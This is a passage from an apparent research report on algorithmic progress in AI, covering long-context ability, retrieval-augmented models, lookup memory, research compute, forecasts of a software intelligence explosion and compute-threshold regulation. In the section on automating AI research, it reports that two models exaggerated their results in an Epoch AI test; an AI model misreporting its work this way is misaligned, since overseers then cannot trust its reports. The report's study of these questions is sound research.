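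The size of a model's context window was a very poor guide to how much of it the model could use. Reasoning seems to have mattered more, since letting the same model reason for longer raised the usable length by a factor of four to eight. Similarly, on MRCR with a million tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores 44.7% without reasoning and 83.3% with it. So part of the improvement in long-context ability comes from reasoning training and requires extra inference compute.

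Epoch AI's fitted trend implies that usable length grew more than 250-fold in nine months, but individual estimates are very noisy. The March, April, May and June 2025 versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro had estimated usable lengths of 123,000, 14,000, 26,000 and 877,000 tokens. The last figure is partly an extrapolation, because the story test stops at 192,000 tokens. On MRCR with eight similar passages instead of two, even the June version scored above 80% only on inputs up to about 8,000 tokens.

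The best models have since nearly solved the harder version. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 96.3% with eight passages and 512,000 to a million tokens of context, up from 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, suggests OpenAI may have overcome one of the lasting problems with long context. Cheaper models do much worse. According to *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, Sol's budget version, Luna, nearly matches Sol on most professional work but scores 41.3% on MRCR, compared with Sol's 91.5%.

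Models have shown larger weaknesses on long-context tasks that are harder than finding a passage. On CorpusQA, which is closer to real work with large document collections, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 71.7% with a million tokens, compared with 92.9% on MRCR. *LOCA-bench* (2026) tested models as agents and found that most completed over 70% of tasks when the description of their environment took 8,000 tokens, but that accuracy fell quickly as the description grew. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) found that several leading models did well on 128,000-token tasks, but that every model's score fell sharply on harder questions. These results predate GPT-6 Astra, so they may understate what the best models can now do.

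### What is a longer window worth in compute?

Longer context may have no compute-equivalent gain. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a model that can process three hours of video. A model whose context window holds only ten minutes can't answer a question that depends on the first and last scenes, however much compute was used to train it. More training compute also can't give a model knowledge of a meeting that took place after its training ended. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* suggests that very long windows could let models keep learning such things after release, by holding their accumulated experience in the prompt.

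A longer context window doesn't help on tasks that fit in a short one, so its average benefit across a benchmark, measured in equivalent training compute, depends almost entirely on the mix of short and long tasks. Suppose two models score 70% on short tasks. The one with a long window also scores 70% on long tasks, while the other scores zero because they don't fit. If 10% of the benchmark consists of long tasks, the short-window model can match the other's average by raising its score on short tasks to 78%. At the slope that Mertens and colleagues found for MMLU-Pro, this takes about 3 times as much training compute. If 20% of the tasks are long, it needs a score of 88%, which takes about 25 times as much compute. If 30% are long, it needs a perfect score, which no finite amount of compute can achieve.

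In practice, models with short windows can still work with long documents, because software can feed them the text in pieces, select passages or summarize earlier work. OpenAI's coding tools summarized earlier work when a long session filled the window, though each summary could lose details such as why an attempted fix had failed. Comparing a long-window model with such a system would give a finite gain, but the result would depend as much on the quality of the software as on the length of the window.

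Byrnes considers long-context methods very important but could not find a figure for their value. He says Amodei's estimate of 4-fold yearly progress might include a factor of more than 100 for them, but he doubts it. He also thinks they should explain part of the 22,000-fold saving that Ho and colleagues inferred, since earlier text helps a model predict what comes next. Longer context could account for some of the saving that the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues left unexplained, but their training texts were too short to test this.

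Davidson and colleagues estimated that putting a few solved examples in the prompt improves performance on SuperGLUE as much as using over 26 times the training compute. This is the closest thing to a measured gain from longer context. A longer window can hold thousands of examples, but a model can learn much of what the task is from the first few, so the rest could add far less.

DeepSeek's tests of V4-Pro provide some evidence about the upper end of context length. The company ran the model with a window of 128,000 tokens, then with 384,000 and a setting that makes it think for longer. Its score on Apex, a set of very hard maths problems, rose from 27.4% to 38.3%, while its score on GPQA Diamond rose by one point. The larger window made the extra reasoning possible, but the model also used more inference compute, so these tests can't separate the two effects.

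## Retrieval

In retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of text far too large for the model's context window and gives the model the few passages relevant to the question. This saves training compute because the model no longer has to memorize everything it might be asked. On the MMLU exam, retrieval has helped about as much as training with roughly 3 to 8 times more compute. The gain is far larger on obscure facts and almost zero on some other tasks.

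### From question to passage

Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Atlas*, tested a Meta system on questions whose answers change over time, such as which football club Theo Walcott plays for. The system first cuts Wikipedia into passages, about 37 million of them in its main collection, with an average of 78 words each. A small model called the retriever turns every passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the retriever turns it into a vector too, and scores each passage by

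s = q1 × d1 + q2 × d2 + q3 × d3 + …

where the q's are the numbers in the question's vector and the d's are those in the passage's. Suppose the question's vector is (2, 1, 0). A passage on Walcott's career with the vector (2, 1, 1) scores 5, and one on a football stadium with the vector (0, 2, 1) scores 2. (Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers.) The language model then reads the highest-scoring passages, typically 20, together with the question, and writes its answer.

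Researchers tested Atlas, a language model that retrieves text from Wikipedia, on questions whose answers changed between 2017 and 2020, such as one whose answer changed from Arsenal to Everton. After training on 248 examples with 2017 answers, Atlas answered 57.7% of the questions correctly using Wikipedia from 2017. When the researchers replaced it with Wikipedia from 2020, without retraining anything, Atlas gave the correct 2020 answer 53.1% of the time. A similar model without retrieval scored 12.1% for 2017 and 2.9% for 2020. Like some benefits of longer context, this improvement has no finite compute-equivalent gain.

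The simplest way to add retrieval is to paste retrieved passages into the prompt of a model that is already trained. Atlas trains the language model and the retriever together, so the model learns to use the passages and the retriever learns which ones help. A model can also write its own search queries, as Toolformer did, and developers can use reinforcement learning to teach it when to search. Such a model can search again after reading a result, but each search adds text for it to process.

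### RETRO and Atlas

DeepMind built retrieval into pre-training on a much larger scale. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch et al., 2021) describes RETRO, a model that divides text into chunks of 64 tokens. After each chunk, RETRO finds similar chunks in a database and uses them, along with the text that followed them in their original documents, to predict what comes next. Given the opening lines of *Hamlet*, RETRO continued the scene almost correctly, but it made up the dialogue when retrieval was switched off.

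RETRO had 7.5 billion parameters and retrieved passages from a database of 1.75 trillion tokens at test time. It predicted text better than Jurassic-1 (178 billion parameters) and Gopher (280 billion) on most parts of the Pile, and performed about as well as GPT-3 overall. On general web text, retrieval helped about as much as making the model ten times larger, and this advantage did not shrink as models grew from 150 million to 7 billion parameters. But retrieval didn't help on mathematics problems and technical chat logs, probably because the passages it found were not useful.

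Atlas applied retrieval to question answering with few examples. With 11 billion parameters and 64 examples, it correctly answered 42.4% of Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, while PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, answered 39.6%. The comparison slightly favors Atlas, which was trained on the examples, while PaLM was only given them in its prompt. A better test compared versions with 3 billion parameters trained on the same examples. The version without retrieval scored 6.5%, and the best version with retrieval scored 45.0%.

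### Fewer parameters, but how much less compute?

As with T0, the ratio of parameters overstates the reduction in training compute, because these smaller models trained on more text than GPT-3. Atlas has 1/16 of GPT-3's parameters but used about 1/9 of its training compute. RETRO has about 1/23 of GPT-3's parameters and used about 1/17 of its training compute.

The ratio also depends on the test. Chinchilla took 14 times as much compute to train as Atlas. Atlas scored 42.4% on Natural Questions, compared with Chinchilla's 35.5%, but only 47.9% on MMLU, compared with Chinchilla's 67.5%.

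Reading the passages takes compute too. Suppose a model with 175 billion parameters handles a question and answer of 200 tokens in total. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, this takes 7 × 10^13 FLOP. A model with 7 billion parameters that also reads five passages of 900 tokens needs

2 × (7 × 10^9) × 4,700 ≈ 6.6 × 10^13 FLOP

The smaller model has 25 times fewer parameters but saves almost no compute on each question. RETRO mostly avoids this problem because a separate network with only about 19 million parameters reads the retrieved text.

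### Measuring the gain in training compute

Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, added retrieval to finished models. They built a datastore, or searchable collection, of 1.4 trillion tokens. Turning text into vectors is cheap compared with training on it, because the retriever is small (177 million parameters) and has no errors to learn from:

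datastore compute ≈ 2 × retriever parameters × datastore tokens

The 1-billion-parameter model in the open Pythia family matched the 12-billion-parameter one on two sets of factual questions when it could search a datastore of 100 billion tokens. Both were trained on 300 billion tokens, so the small model and its datastore took about 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP and the large model about 2.2 × 10^22, a compute-equivalent gain of about 12. But on MMLU and a medical exam, Pythia models stayed close to random guessing even with retrieval. Better-trained models did benefit from retrieval on those exams, which suggests that a model needs some skill before it can use a passage for anything harder than finding a name or date.

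In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model gains from looking things up in its own training data. They trained five models with 6 to 78 billion parameters and used a fitted S-shaped curve to convert the improvements in MMLU score into compute, as Ho and Berg did for reasoning training. On average, retrieval improved scores as much as using 4.9 times the compute would.

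| Training FLOP | MMLU without retrieval | MMLU with retrieval | Gain, as published | Gain, with both scores read off the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 × 10^21 | 48.7% | 60.6% | 5.3 | 7.8 |
| 1.9 × 10^22 | 60.2% | 69.4% | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| 7.0 × 10^22 | 66.2% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| 1.7 × 10^23 | 71.1% | 77.8% | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| 7.3 × 10^23 | 76.3% | 81.9% | 2.9 | 4.0 |

The published gains rise and then fall, and Fang and colleagues suggest that retrieval first benefits from a better base model and then meets diminishing returns. But some of this pattern is noise. Even without retrieval, the largest model scored slightly below the curve, which lowers its published gain, and the second-smallest scored above it, which raises its gain. The last column corrects for this by using the curve for both scores, not just the one with retrieval. The corrected gains fall steadily and level off at about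 4, so there is less reason to expect the gain to disappear in larger models.

Surprisingly, a model gains from retrieving text it has already trained on. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in smaller models. For models with 0.7 to 3 billion parameters, retrieving from their own training data gave 72 to 92% of the benefit of retrieving from new text. Pre-training evidently leaves much of the information in its data unlearned or hard to recall, so better training methods might achieve some of the same gain without a datastore.

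The two studies of datastore size seem to disagree. Shao and colleagues saw no sign of saturation on several tasks up to 1.4 trillion tokens, while Singh and colleagues found that a datastore with one token per model parameter already gave a median of 91% of the largest gain they observed. Their fitted formula helps to reconcile these results. The reduction in loss is

G × log(1 + η × R)

where R is the size of the datastore in billions of tokens and G depends on the model's size and training. With η at 1 million, the highest value the researchers allowed, each tenfold increase in R adds only a sixth as much as the first billion tokens did. The gain never stops growing, but most of it comes early.

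Singh and colleagues also found that retrieval raised the probability of the right answer most in small models, but raised accuracy on multiple-choice tests most in larger ones. With retrieval, a small model may give the right answer a much higher probability but still choose a wrong one.

### Where retrieval helps

Fang and colleagues also added retrieval to Llama 3.1 8B, with a second small model to put the best passages first.

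| Test | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 1.5% | 74.0% |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 71.6% | 77.7% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 48.7% | 56.8% |
| GPQA, physics | 28.3% | 36.0% |
| GPQA, chemistry | 26.4% | 28.6% |
| GPQA, biology | 46.2% | 46.7% |

The gain from retrieval is much larger on obscure facts than on other questions, and it depends on having the right source. Over 70% of SimpleQA's answers are on Wikipedia, but popular Wikipedia datasets for training models leave out many tables and lists. Using a more complete version raised the SimpleQA score from 55.4% to 69.0% with the same language model.

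Retrieval helps with more than recall. In the pre-training experiments, its average gain was 6.2 on MMLU's science and mathematics questions and 2.5 on the humanities. Fang and colleagues suggest that scientific and mathematical knowledge may be harder to absorb in pre-training, and that the extra text may let the model do more processing as well as supply more facts.

There is less evidence about misleading passages. Fang and colleagues suspect that when retrieval fails to help, the model has usually ignored the passages, since adding them changed fewer answers than using a larger model did. Adding irrelevant web text to the datastore also did little harm on SimpleQA. Outdated passages are more harmful because they look relevant. With Wikipedia from 2017, Atlas gave the correct 2020 answer only 1.5% of the time, slightly less often than the model with no retrieval. Newer passages can also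 lower accuracy. For many of the Natural Questions, the expected answer is the one that was correct in 2018, and replacing Wikipedia from that year with the 2021 version lowered Atlas's score from 45.1% to 41.3%.

### Lookup memory inside the model

DeepSeek has moved a simpler kind of lookup into the model. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a large table of vectors that the model learns in training. At each position, a fixed formula turns the last few tokens into row numbers in the table, and the model fetches those rows, with no documents or search involved. Engram is meant to store common phrases and names directly, because an ordinary transformer uses several layers to work out what they refer to.

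The same phrase can mean different things, so a gate controls how much the fetched information counts:

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−h·k / √d))

Here h is a vector for the model's current representation of the text, k is a vector computed from the fetched rows, d is the length of each vector, and h·k is the same kind of score a retriever uses. The model multiplies the fetched information by α before adding it. For example, "big apple" usually means New York, so α should be close to 0 when the phrase appears in a recipe, where information about the city is irrelevant.

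DeepSeek compared a 27-billion-parameter model that included Engram with a mixture of experts with the same number of parameters and the same training compute. Engram raised the score on MMLU by 3.4 points, on a set of hard reasoning tasks by 5.0 and on a mathematics test by 2.4. Cheng and colleagues attribute the gain in reasoning to Engram freeing layers for other work. In smaller experiments, the model did best when the table received 20 to 25% of the parameters that a mixture of experts leaves idle for each token. A much larger share left the model with too few experts.

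A larger table adds almost no arithmetic, since the model still fetches the same number of rows. The rows depend only on the tokens, so the computer can fetch them early from its ordinary memory, which is much cheaper than the memory on an AI chip. A table of 100 billion parameters slowed the model by less than 3%. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* uses 196 billion parameters of this kind. The usual rule for training compute counts only active parameters, so these add almost nothing to it, and their whole benefit counts as algorithmic progress even though they require more memory.

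### Test text in the datastore

A database built from the web may contain the test text. When RETRO could search its full database, its perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between) fell from 23.0 to 3.9 on a set of Wikipedia articles. Borgeaud and colleagues attribute part of this drop to near-copies of the articles that their filter had missed. To check how much copying mattered, they looked only at chunks that shared fewer than 8 consecutive tokens with their closest matches. RETRO still beat the ordinary model on these chunks, though its lead shrank on the tests with leaked text.

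Leakage seems to matter less for question answering. Izacard and colleagues estimated that 2.8% of MMLU questions appeared in their web collection, and removing suspect passages lowered Atlas's score from 56.4% to 55.8%. Fang and colleagues found 14.1% of MMLU and 32.0% of MATH-500 in widely used training data. Filtering out documents that overlapped with the questions hardly changed the MMLU gain. It reduced the MATH-500 gain more, but left a clear improvement. Ordinary models train on the same leaked questions, and removing a document from a finished model is harder than deleting it from a datastore.

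### Costs outside the training run

The gains published by Fang and colleagues exclude the compute needed to build the datastore. Their retriever has 0.6 billion parameters and their data contains about 1.2 trillion tokens, so turning the text into vectors took around 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP. This is a quarter of the smallest model's training compute, but only 0.2% of the largest model's. Including it lowers the smallest model's gain from 5.3 to 4.2. Singh and colleagues used a retriever with 8 billion parameters, and building their datastore took 12 times as much compute as training their smallest language model.

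Training the retriever alongside the language model also takes more compute, because the stored vectors go out of date as the retriever changes and have to be recomputed. Atlas's developers estimated that recomputing all 37 million vectors every 1,000 steps added about 30% to the compute for that stage of training.

Retrieval databases vary widely in size. RETRO's full database needed 93 terabytes. Singh and colleagues compressed the vectors for 20 billion tokens to about 4 gigabytes, and the text needed up to 80 gigabytes more.

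Retrieval may use the most compute when the model answers questions. For the 3-billion-parameter model that Singh and colleagues trained, searching and reading the passages added about 3 × 10^13 FLOP per question. This adds up to 2.2% of the model's training compute over a million questions, and 22 times the training compute over a billion. At a billion questions, a larger model without retrieval could well use less compute overall.

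## How far algorithmic progress depends on compute

Developers found most of the methods described so far while their compute was growing several-fold a year. If that growth slowed, algorithmic progress would probably slow too, because researchers need compute to test new methods, and some methods save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. The strength of these two effects determines how far AI could improve without more chips, and how long a legal limit on training compute would remain effective.

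### What experiments cost

In 2024, OpenAI spent about ten times as much on compute for research and development as on the final training runs of the models it released. Epoch AI based this estimate on press reports that OpenAI's costs for the year included $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI spread its research costs over several years, so Epoch AI assumed that it actually spent about $2 billion on research in 2024, for a total of $5 billion, excluding $1.8 billion for inference. The final runs for GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and the other models of that period cost about $500 million. The rest paid for trial runs, synthetic data, unreleased models and other work.

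Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI). They probably accounted for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

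Companies can't test everything on small models. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good in small models but not in large ones. Conversely, preference training and reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model as weak as GPT-2, so researchers needed larger models to find out that they worked.

Still, the amount companies spend on experiments doesn't show how much progress would slow if they spent less. A company with plenty of chips may run experiments that more careful planning would have made unnecessary.

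### Trading researchers for compute

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily researchers can replace compute. They used a standard formula from economics for the effective amount of research, F:

F = (a × K^p + (1 − a) × L^p)^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1) / σ

K is research compute, L is research labour, and a is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily one can replace the other. Suppose a is 0.5 and K stays at 1 while L rises from 1 to 1,000, perhaps because a company starts using AI systems as researchers. If σ is 2, effective research rises 266-fold. If σ is 0.5, it roughly doubles, and no number of extra researchers could raise it beyond double.

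Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how AI companies responded to prices. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If compute and researchers can easily substitute for each other, companies should have bought far more compute per employee. The 27 yearly observations, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, gave a σ of 2.58, meaning that when pay rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, companies used about 2.6% more compute per employee.

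But frontier models also grew during those years, and useful experiments may have to grow with them. Whitfill and Wu therefore tested another version of the model, replacing K with the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

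The data are too weak to show which version is right. Companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third as large as training compute. For the version that counts experiments, this means assuming that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed. Epoch AI's breakdown suggests a very different ratio, since OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D compute in 2024 as on final training runs. The error would matter only if the true ratio changed over time, and outsiders don't know whether it did.

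Evidence from other industries supports the view that compute is a bottleneck. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes an argument by Epoch AI that relies on an estimate that σ is 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. With equal weights in the formula above, this value means that unlimited labour could raise output only about fivefold.

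However, researchers can choose their experiments better or learn more from small ones. If they can predict the result of a frontier-sized run from one a thousandth as large, the compute for one big experiment is enough for a thousand small ones. AI systems that made such predictions better than human researchers would make compute less of a bottleneck, even if σ is low.

### If compute growth slows

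Compute may not keep growing at its recent rate. Epoch AI notes that investment in AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year and that frontier models can't keep scaling up unless construction accelerates.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much a slowdown would delay progress. They measured capability by METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes with a given reliability. Their model has two parts:

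g_Y = b × (g_C + g_A)

g_A = (λ / β) × g_E

Each g is a yearly logarithmic growth rate, so a quantity that grows 4-fold a year has g = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and E is experiment compute. The constant b is how strongly the time horizon responds to effective compute, λ is how much research benefits from more experiments, and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

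If training and experiment compute both grow at the same rate g, then

g_Y = b × (1 + λ / β) × g

so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. This result follows from the assumption that research depends only on experiment compute, which also rules out a software-driven explosion from the start. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, halving compute growth lowered time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

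They checked the first equation on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members differ in size but share the same methods. A single slope of about b = 0.454 fitted both families fairly well, which means that ten times as much training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The trend flattened somewhat for the largest models. Two families are also limited evidence.

The same equation gives an estimate of algorithmic progress. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every 7 months, a g_Y of 1.19. If training compute grew 4-fold a year, then

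g_A = 1.19 / 0.454 − 1.39 = 1.23

or 3.4-fold a year. With their own data on compute, Whitfill and colleagues got 3.5-fold, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 37. This is close to the factor of 3 from Ho and colleagues, although it also includes some post-training gains.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. With that slowdown, models would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be 7 years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. If the flattening at the top of the Llama and Qwen data is real, delays would be longer. For example, the delay to a one-week time horizon at 50% reliability would be 7 years instead of 2.

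These dates already look too late. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. A month of work, about 167 hours, is 2.6 doublings beyond that, which would take less than 10 months at the new rate. However, METR now uses harder tasks, so the old and new figures aren't strictly comparable.

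The faster rate is also a problem for the model. OpenAI's R&D compute had grown about as fast as its time horizons, roughly 3.3-fold a year. A doubling time of 3.6 months would require compute to grow about 10-fold a year. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Even with cheaper computation, its compute would grow less than 5-fold. If compute still grew 4-fold a year and b were still 0.454, algorithmic efficiency would have to rise 40-fold a year to produce the faster rate.

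More likely, b has changed. The Llama and Qwen models came before most developers adopted reasoning training, which may have made time horizons respond more strongly to compute. AI help with research may also have contributed. A compute slowdown could still delay progress considerably, but the length of the delay depends on b, which seems to have changed over time.

### Improvement with a fixed stock of chips

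Some researchers expect that once AI can do AI research, progress could accelerate without more compute, because better AI would do more research and produce still better AI. Forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that this feedback could be strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

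Whether it is depends largely on the returns to research, r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

Both rates are logarithmic, so r is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, and better efficiency lets the same chips run proportionally more AI researchers. Progress then keeps speeding up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. If r is 1.2, a doubling of cumulative research makes efficiency 2.3 times as high. The next doubling of cumulative research needs twice as much work, but with 2.3 times as many researchers it takes only 87% as long. If r is 0.8, efficiency becomes only 1.74 times as high, and the next doubling takes 15% longer.

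*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists central estimates of r from earlier studies, ranging from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. The estimate depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is disputed. Tadepalli estimates that research staff at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. At that growth rate, r is about 1.3 if efficiency grew 3-fold a year and about 2.7 if it grew 10-fold.

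The estimate of r also depends on what counts as a research input. If experiment compute drives progress, and it grew 4-fold a year, then 3-fold growth in efficiency gives an r of only 0.8. In the model Whitfill and Wu used, an r above 1 is enough for an explosion only if σ is also above 1. If σ is below 1, fixed compute limits how much AI researchers can achieve, however many of them there are.

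### Does scale dependence lower r?

In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho argues that most estimates of r are too high because they ignore scale dependence. Dividing the whole measured gain in efficiency by the growth in research inputs attributes all of it to research, but part of the gain comes from larger training runs. That part would disappear in an intelligence explosion with fixed compute.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* compares the 155-fold gain that an earlier version of the Origin paper implied for runs fixed at 10^18 FLOP with the 21,400-fold gain when training runs grew. By these figures, fixing compute would have halved the rate of progress on a logarithmic scale.

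Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that scale dependence lowers r but expects the effect to be small. The reason is that AI companies probably compare their new methods with those from a few months or a year earlier, and not with the methods of 2012. Their training compute grows much less in that time. Davidson explains this with invented numbers:

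| | Usual comparison | Comparison at the earlier year's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used with 2026 methods | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Compute that 2025 methods need to match the result | 10^26 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Gain | 3.3 | 2.5 |

Only the lower figure is relevant to an intelligence explosion, because a company with a fixed stock of chips couldn't triple the size of its training run to take full advantage of the new methods.

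How much this correction matters depends on how close r is to 1. The logarithm of 2.5 is about three-quarters of the logarithm of 3.3, so r falls by about a quarter. If research inputs grow 2.4-fold a year, r drops from 1.4 to about 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1 needed for an explosion.

The real correction could be smaller or larger. In Davidson's example, the advantage of the new methods grows by about 80% with each tenfold increase in compute. In the experiments described earlier, the advantage of model growth rose by 12% with each tenfold increase, and that of the transformer over the LSTM rose by 140%. In Davidson's example, the first rate would lower r by about 5% and the second by about 35%. Most new methods in any one year improve the transformer rather than replace it, so the low end seems more likely for pre-training. Hardly anyone has measured how the advantage of new post-training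 methods changes with scale. Davidson suggests that AI companies publish the comparison at equal compute, which they could probably make from their existing experiments.

Scale dependence may also make an explosion more likely if it starts later. Forethought points out that larger runs might make new kinds of methods worthwhile. There might therefore be more methods to discover in an explosion that began when companies could afford runs of 10^32 FLOP than in one that began at 10^27. This is speculative, but it means that past progress with small runs is a poor guide to future progress with very large ones.

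Ho thinks the higher estimates of algorithmic progress make an explosion more likely, while scale dependence makes it less likely. Overall, he considers it less likely than he did before studying the question, but still possible. AI researchers might find methods that work well without more compute, or improve models mainly through better data and practice tasks. But Ho suspects that if such methods were easy to find, people would have found more of them already. He estimates about a 15% chance that software will improve 100,000-fold within a year of automating AI research.

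### Efficiency and capability

The usual definition of r treats research as one quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli considers this implausible and divides AI's contribution into two parts. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a given amount of inference compute does on those tasks. If AI becomes more efficient but can't learn the remaining tasks, people have to do them, which slows the rest of the research. If AI learns more tasks but doesn't become more efficient, the same chips have to be divided among more tasks. An explosion therefore requires returns above 1 for both capability and efficiency.

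For efficiency, Tadepalli mainly uses the fall in the inference compute needed for a given score, which Gundlach and colleagues estimated from prices, and combines it with three estimates for training. The result is growth of about 2.5-fold a year, or 0.92 in logarithms. Research inputs grew by 0.86, so the returns to efficiency are

0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The returns to capability, estimated from METR's time horizons and the length of typical research tasks, are 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

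Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the plausible range of each input, and an explosion occurred in 49% of them. That figure depends on the ranges, which Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, so it is not the probability of an explosion. A more reliable result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. METR's faster doubling time would therefore make little difference, since it would raise the returns to capability to about 4.1 but leave the returns to efficiency unchanged.

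The rate at which efficiency improves was the largest source of uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of that uncertainty, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

The model leaves out experiment compute, as Tadepalli acknowledges. If AI researchers can't do much without more experiments, an explosion is less likely than these results suggest. The model also assumes that AI never takes over every research task, and that having better judgement than any human about which ideas to pursue would only help AI do the same tasks more efficiently.

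*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses a different test, based on how much AI already helps. It calculates that progress would accelerate without more people or chips if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of their own productivity suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents arrived. That is below the threshold but seems to be rising, though self-reports are weak evidence.

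Even if progress accelerates, it may not do so without limit. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, highlights the generation time, the time AI takes to produce its improved successor. Capability can't approach infinity by a particular date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero, though growth can be faster than exponential without this. Large training runs now take months, so developers would need much quicker ways to improve a model to shorten the generation time that far.

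Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) directly tested whether current models can do the research. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen, and let them run experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%. Both models also exaggerated their results. Two newer models came closer, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it. This was only one task, but it suggests that access to experiments isn't yet enough for AI to replace human researchers.

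### How long a compute threshold lasts

Some proposals for regulating AI would ban training runs above a certain amount of compute. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes how algorithmic progress weakens such a ban. If developers can train a dangerous model with less compute than the threshold, governments have to lower it. Eventually, these training runs could become small enough to do on chip clusters that nobody monitors.

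Suppose a capability takes 10^26 FLOP to reach today, and governments ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, a limit that one proposed international agreement recommends. If the compute needed falls by a factor of q each year, it drops below the limit after

t = ln(10^26 / 10^24) / ln q

years. At 3-fold a year, this takes 4.2 years. At 10-fold, it takes 2 years.

Scale dependence would make the threshold last longer, because methods that save a lot of compute at 10^26 FLOP may save less at 10^24. If it halved the logarithmic rate of progress, as in the calculation for runs of 10^18 FLOP, the two periods would double to 8.4 and 4 years. Halving is probably too large a correction, because a run of 10^24 FLOP is a million times larger than one of 10^18 and already benefits from most scale-dependent methods.

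A ban would also slow the search for new methods if it prevented large experiments. Forethought concludes that limits on training runs may work reasonably well even without strict limits on research. Letting training runs grow while trying to hold back better algorithms looks much harder, because the advantage of a scale-dependent method becomes difficult to miss as runs grow. Even a badly designed transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale, so somebody would almost certainly have noticed by now.

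Catch-up progress makes the threshold fail sooner once a company has trained a model with the dangerous capability. At the median catch-up rate of 16-fold a year, the compute required for that capability falls from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP in 20 months. At 60-fold a year, the same drop takes just over 13 months. Epoch AI reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip have trailed the frontier by a year or less, though these models don't necessarily match the best ones at everything.

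The threshold is therefore more effective if governments impose it before anyone trains the dangerous model. Followers would have no teacher model to copy and no proof that a particular approach works. Barnett also argues that governments could hardly verify that a developer had deleted every copy of such a model, because running it might take only a few chips even if training it took 10,000 or more.

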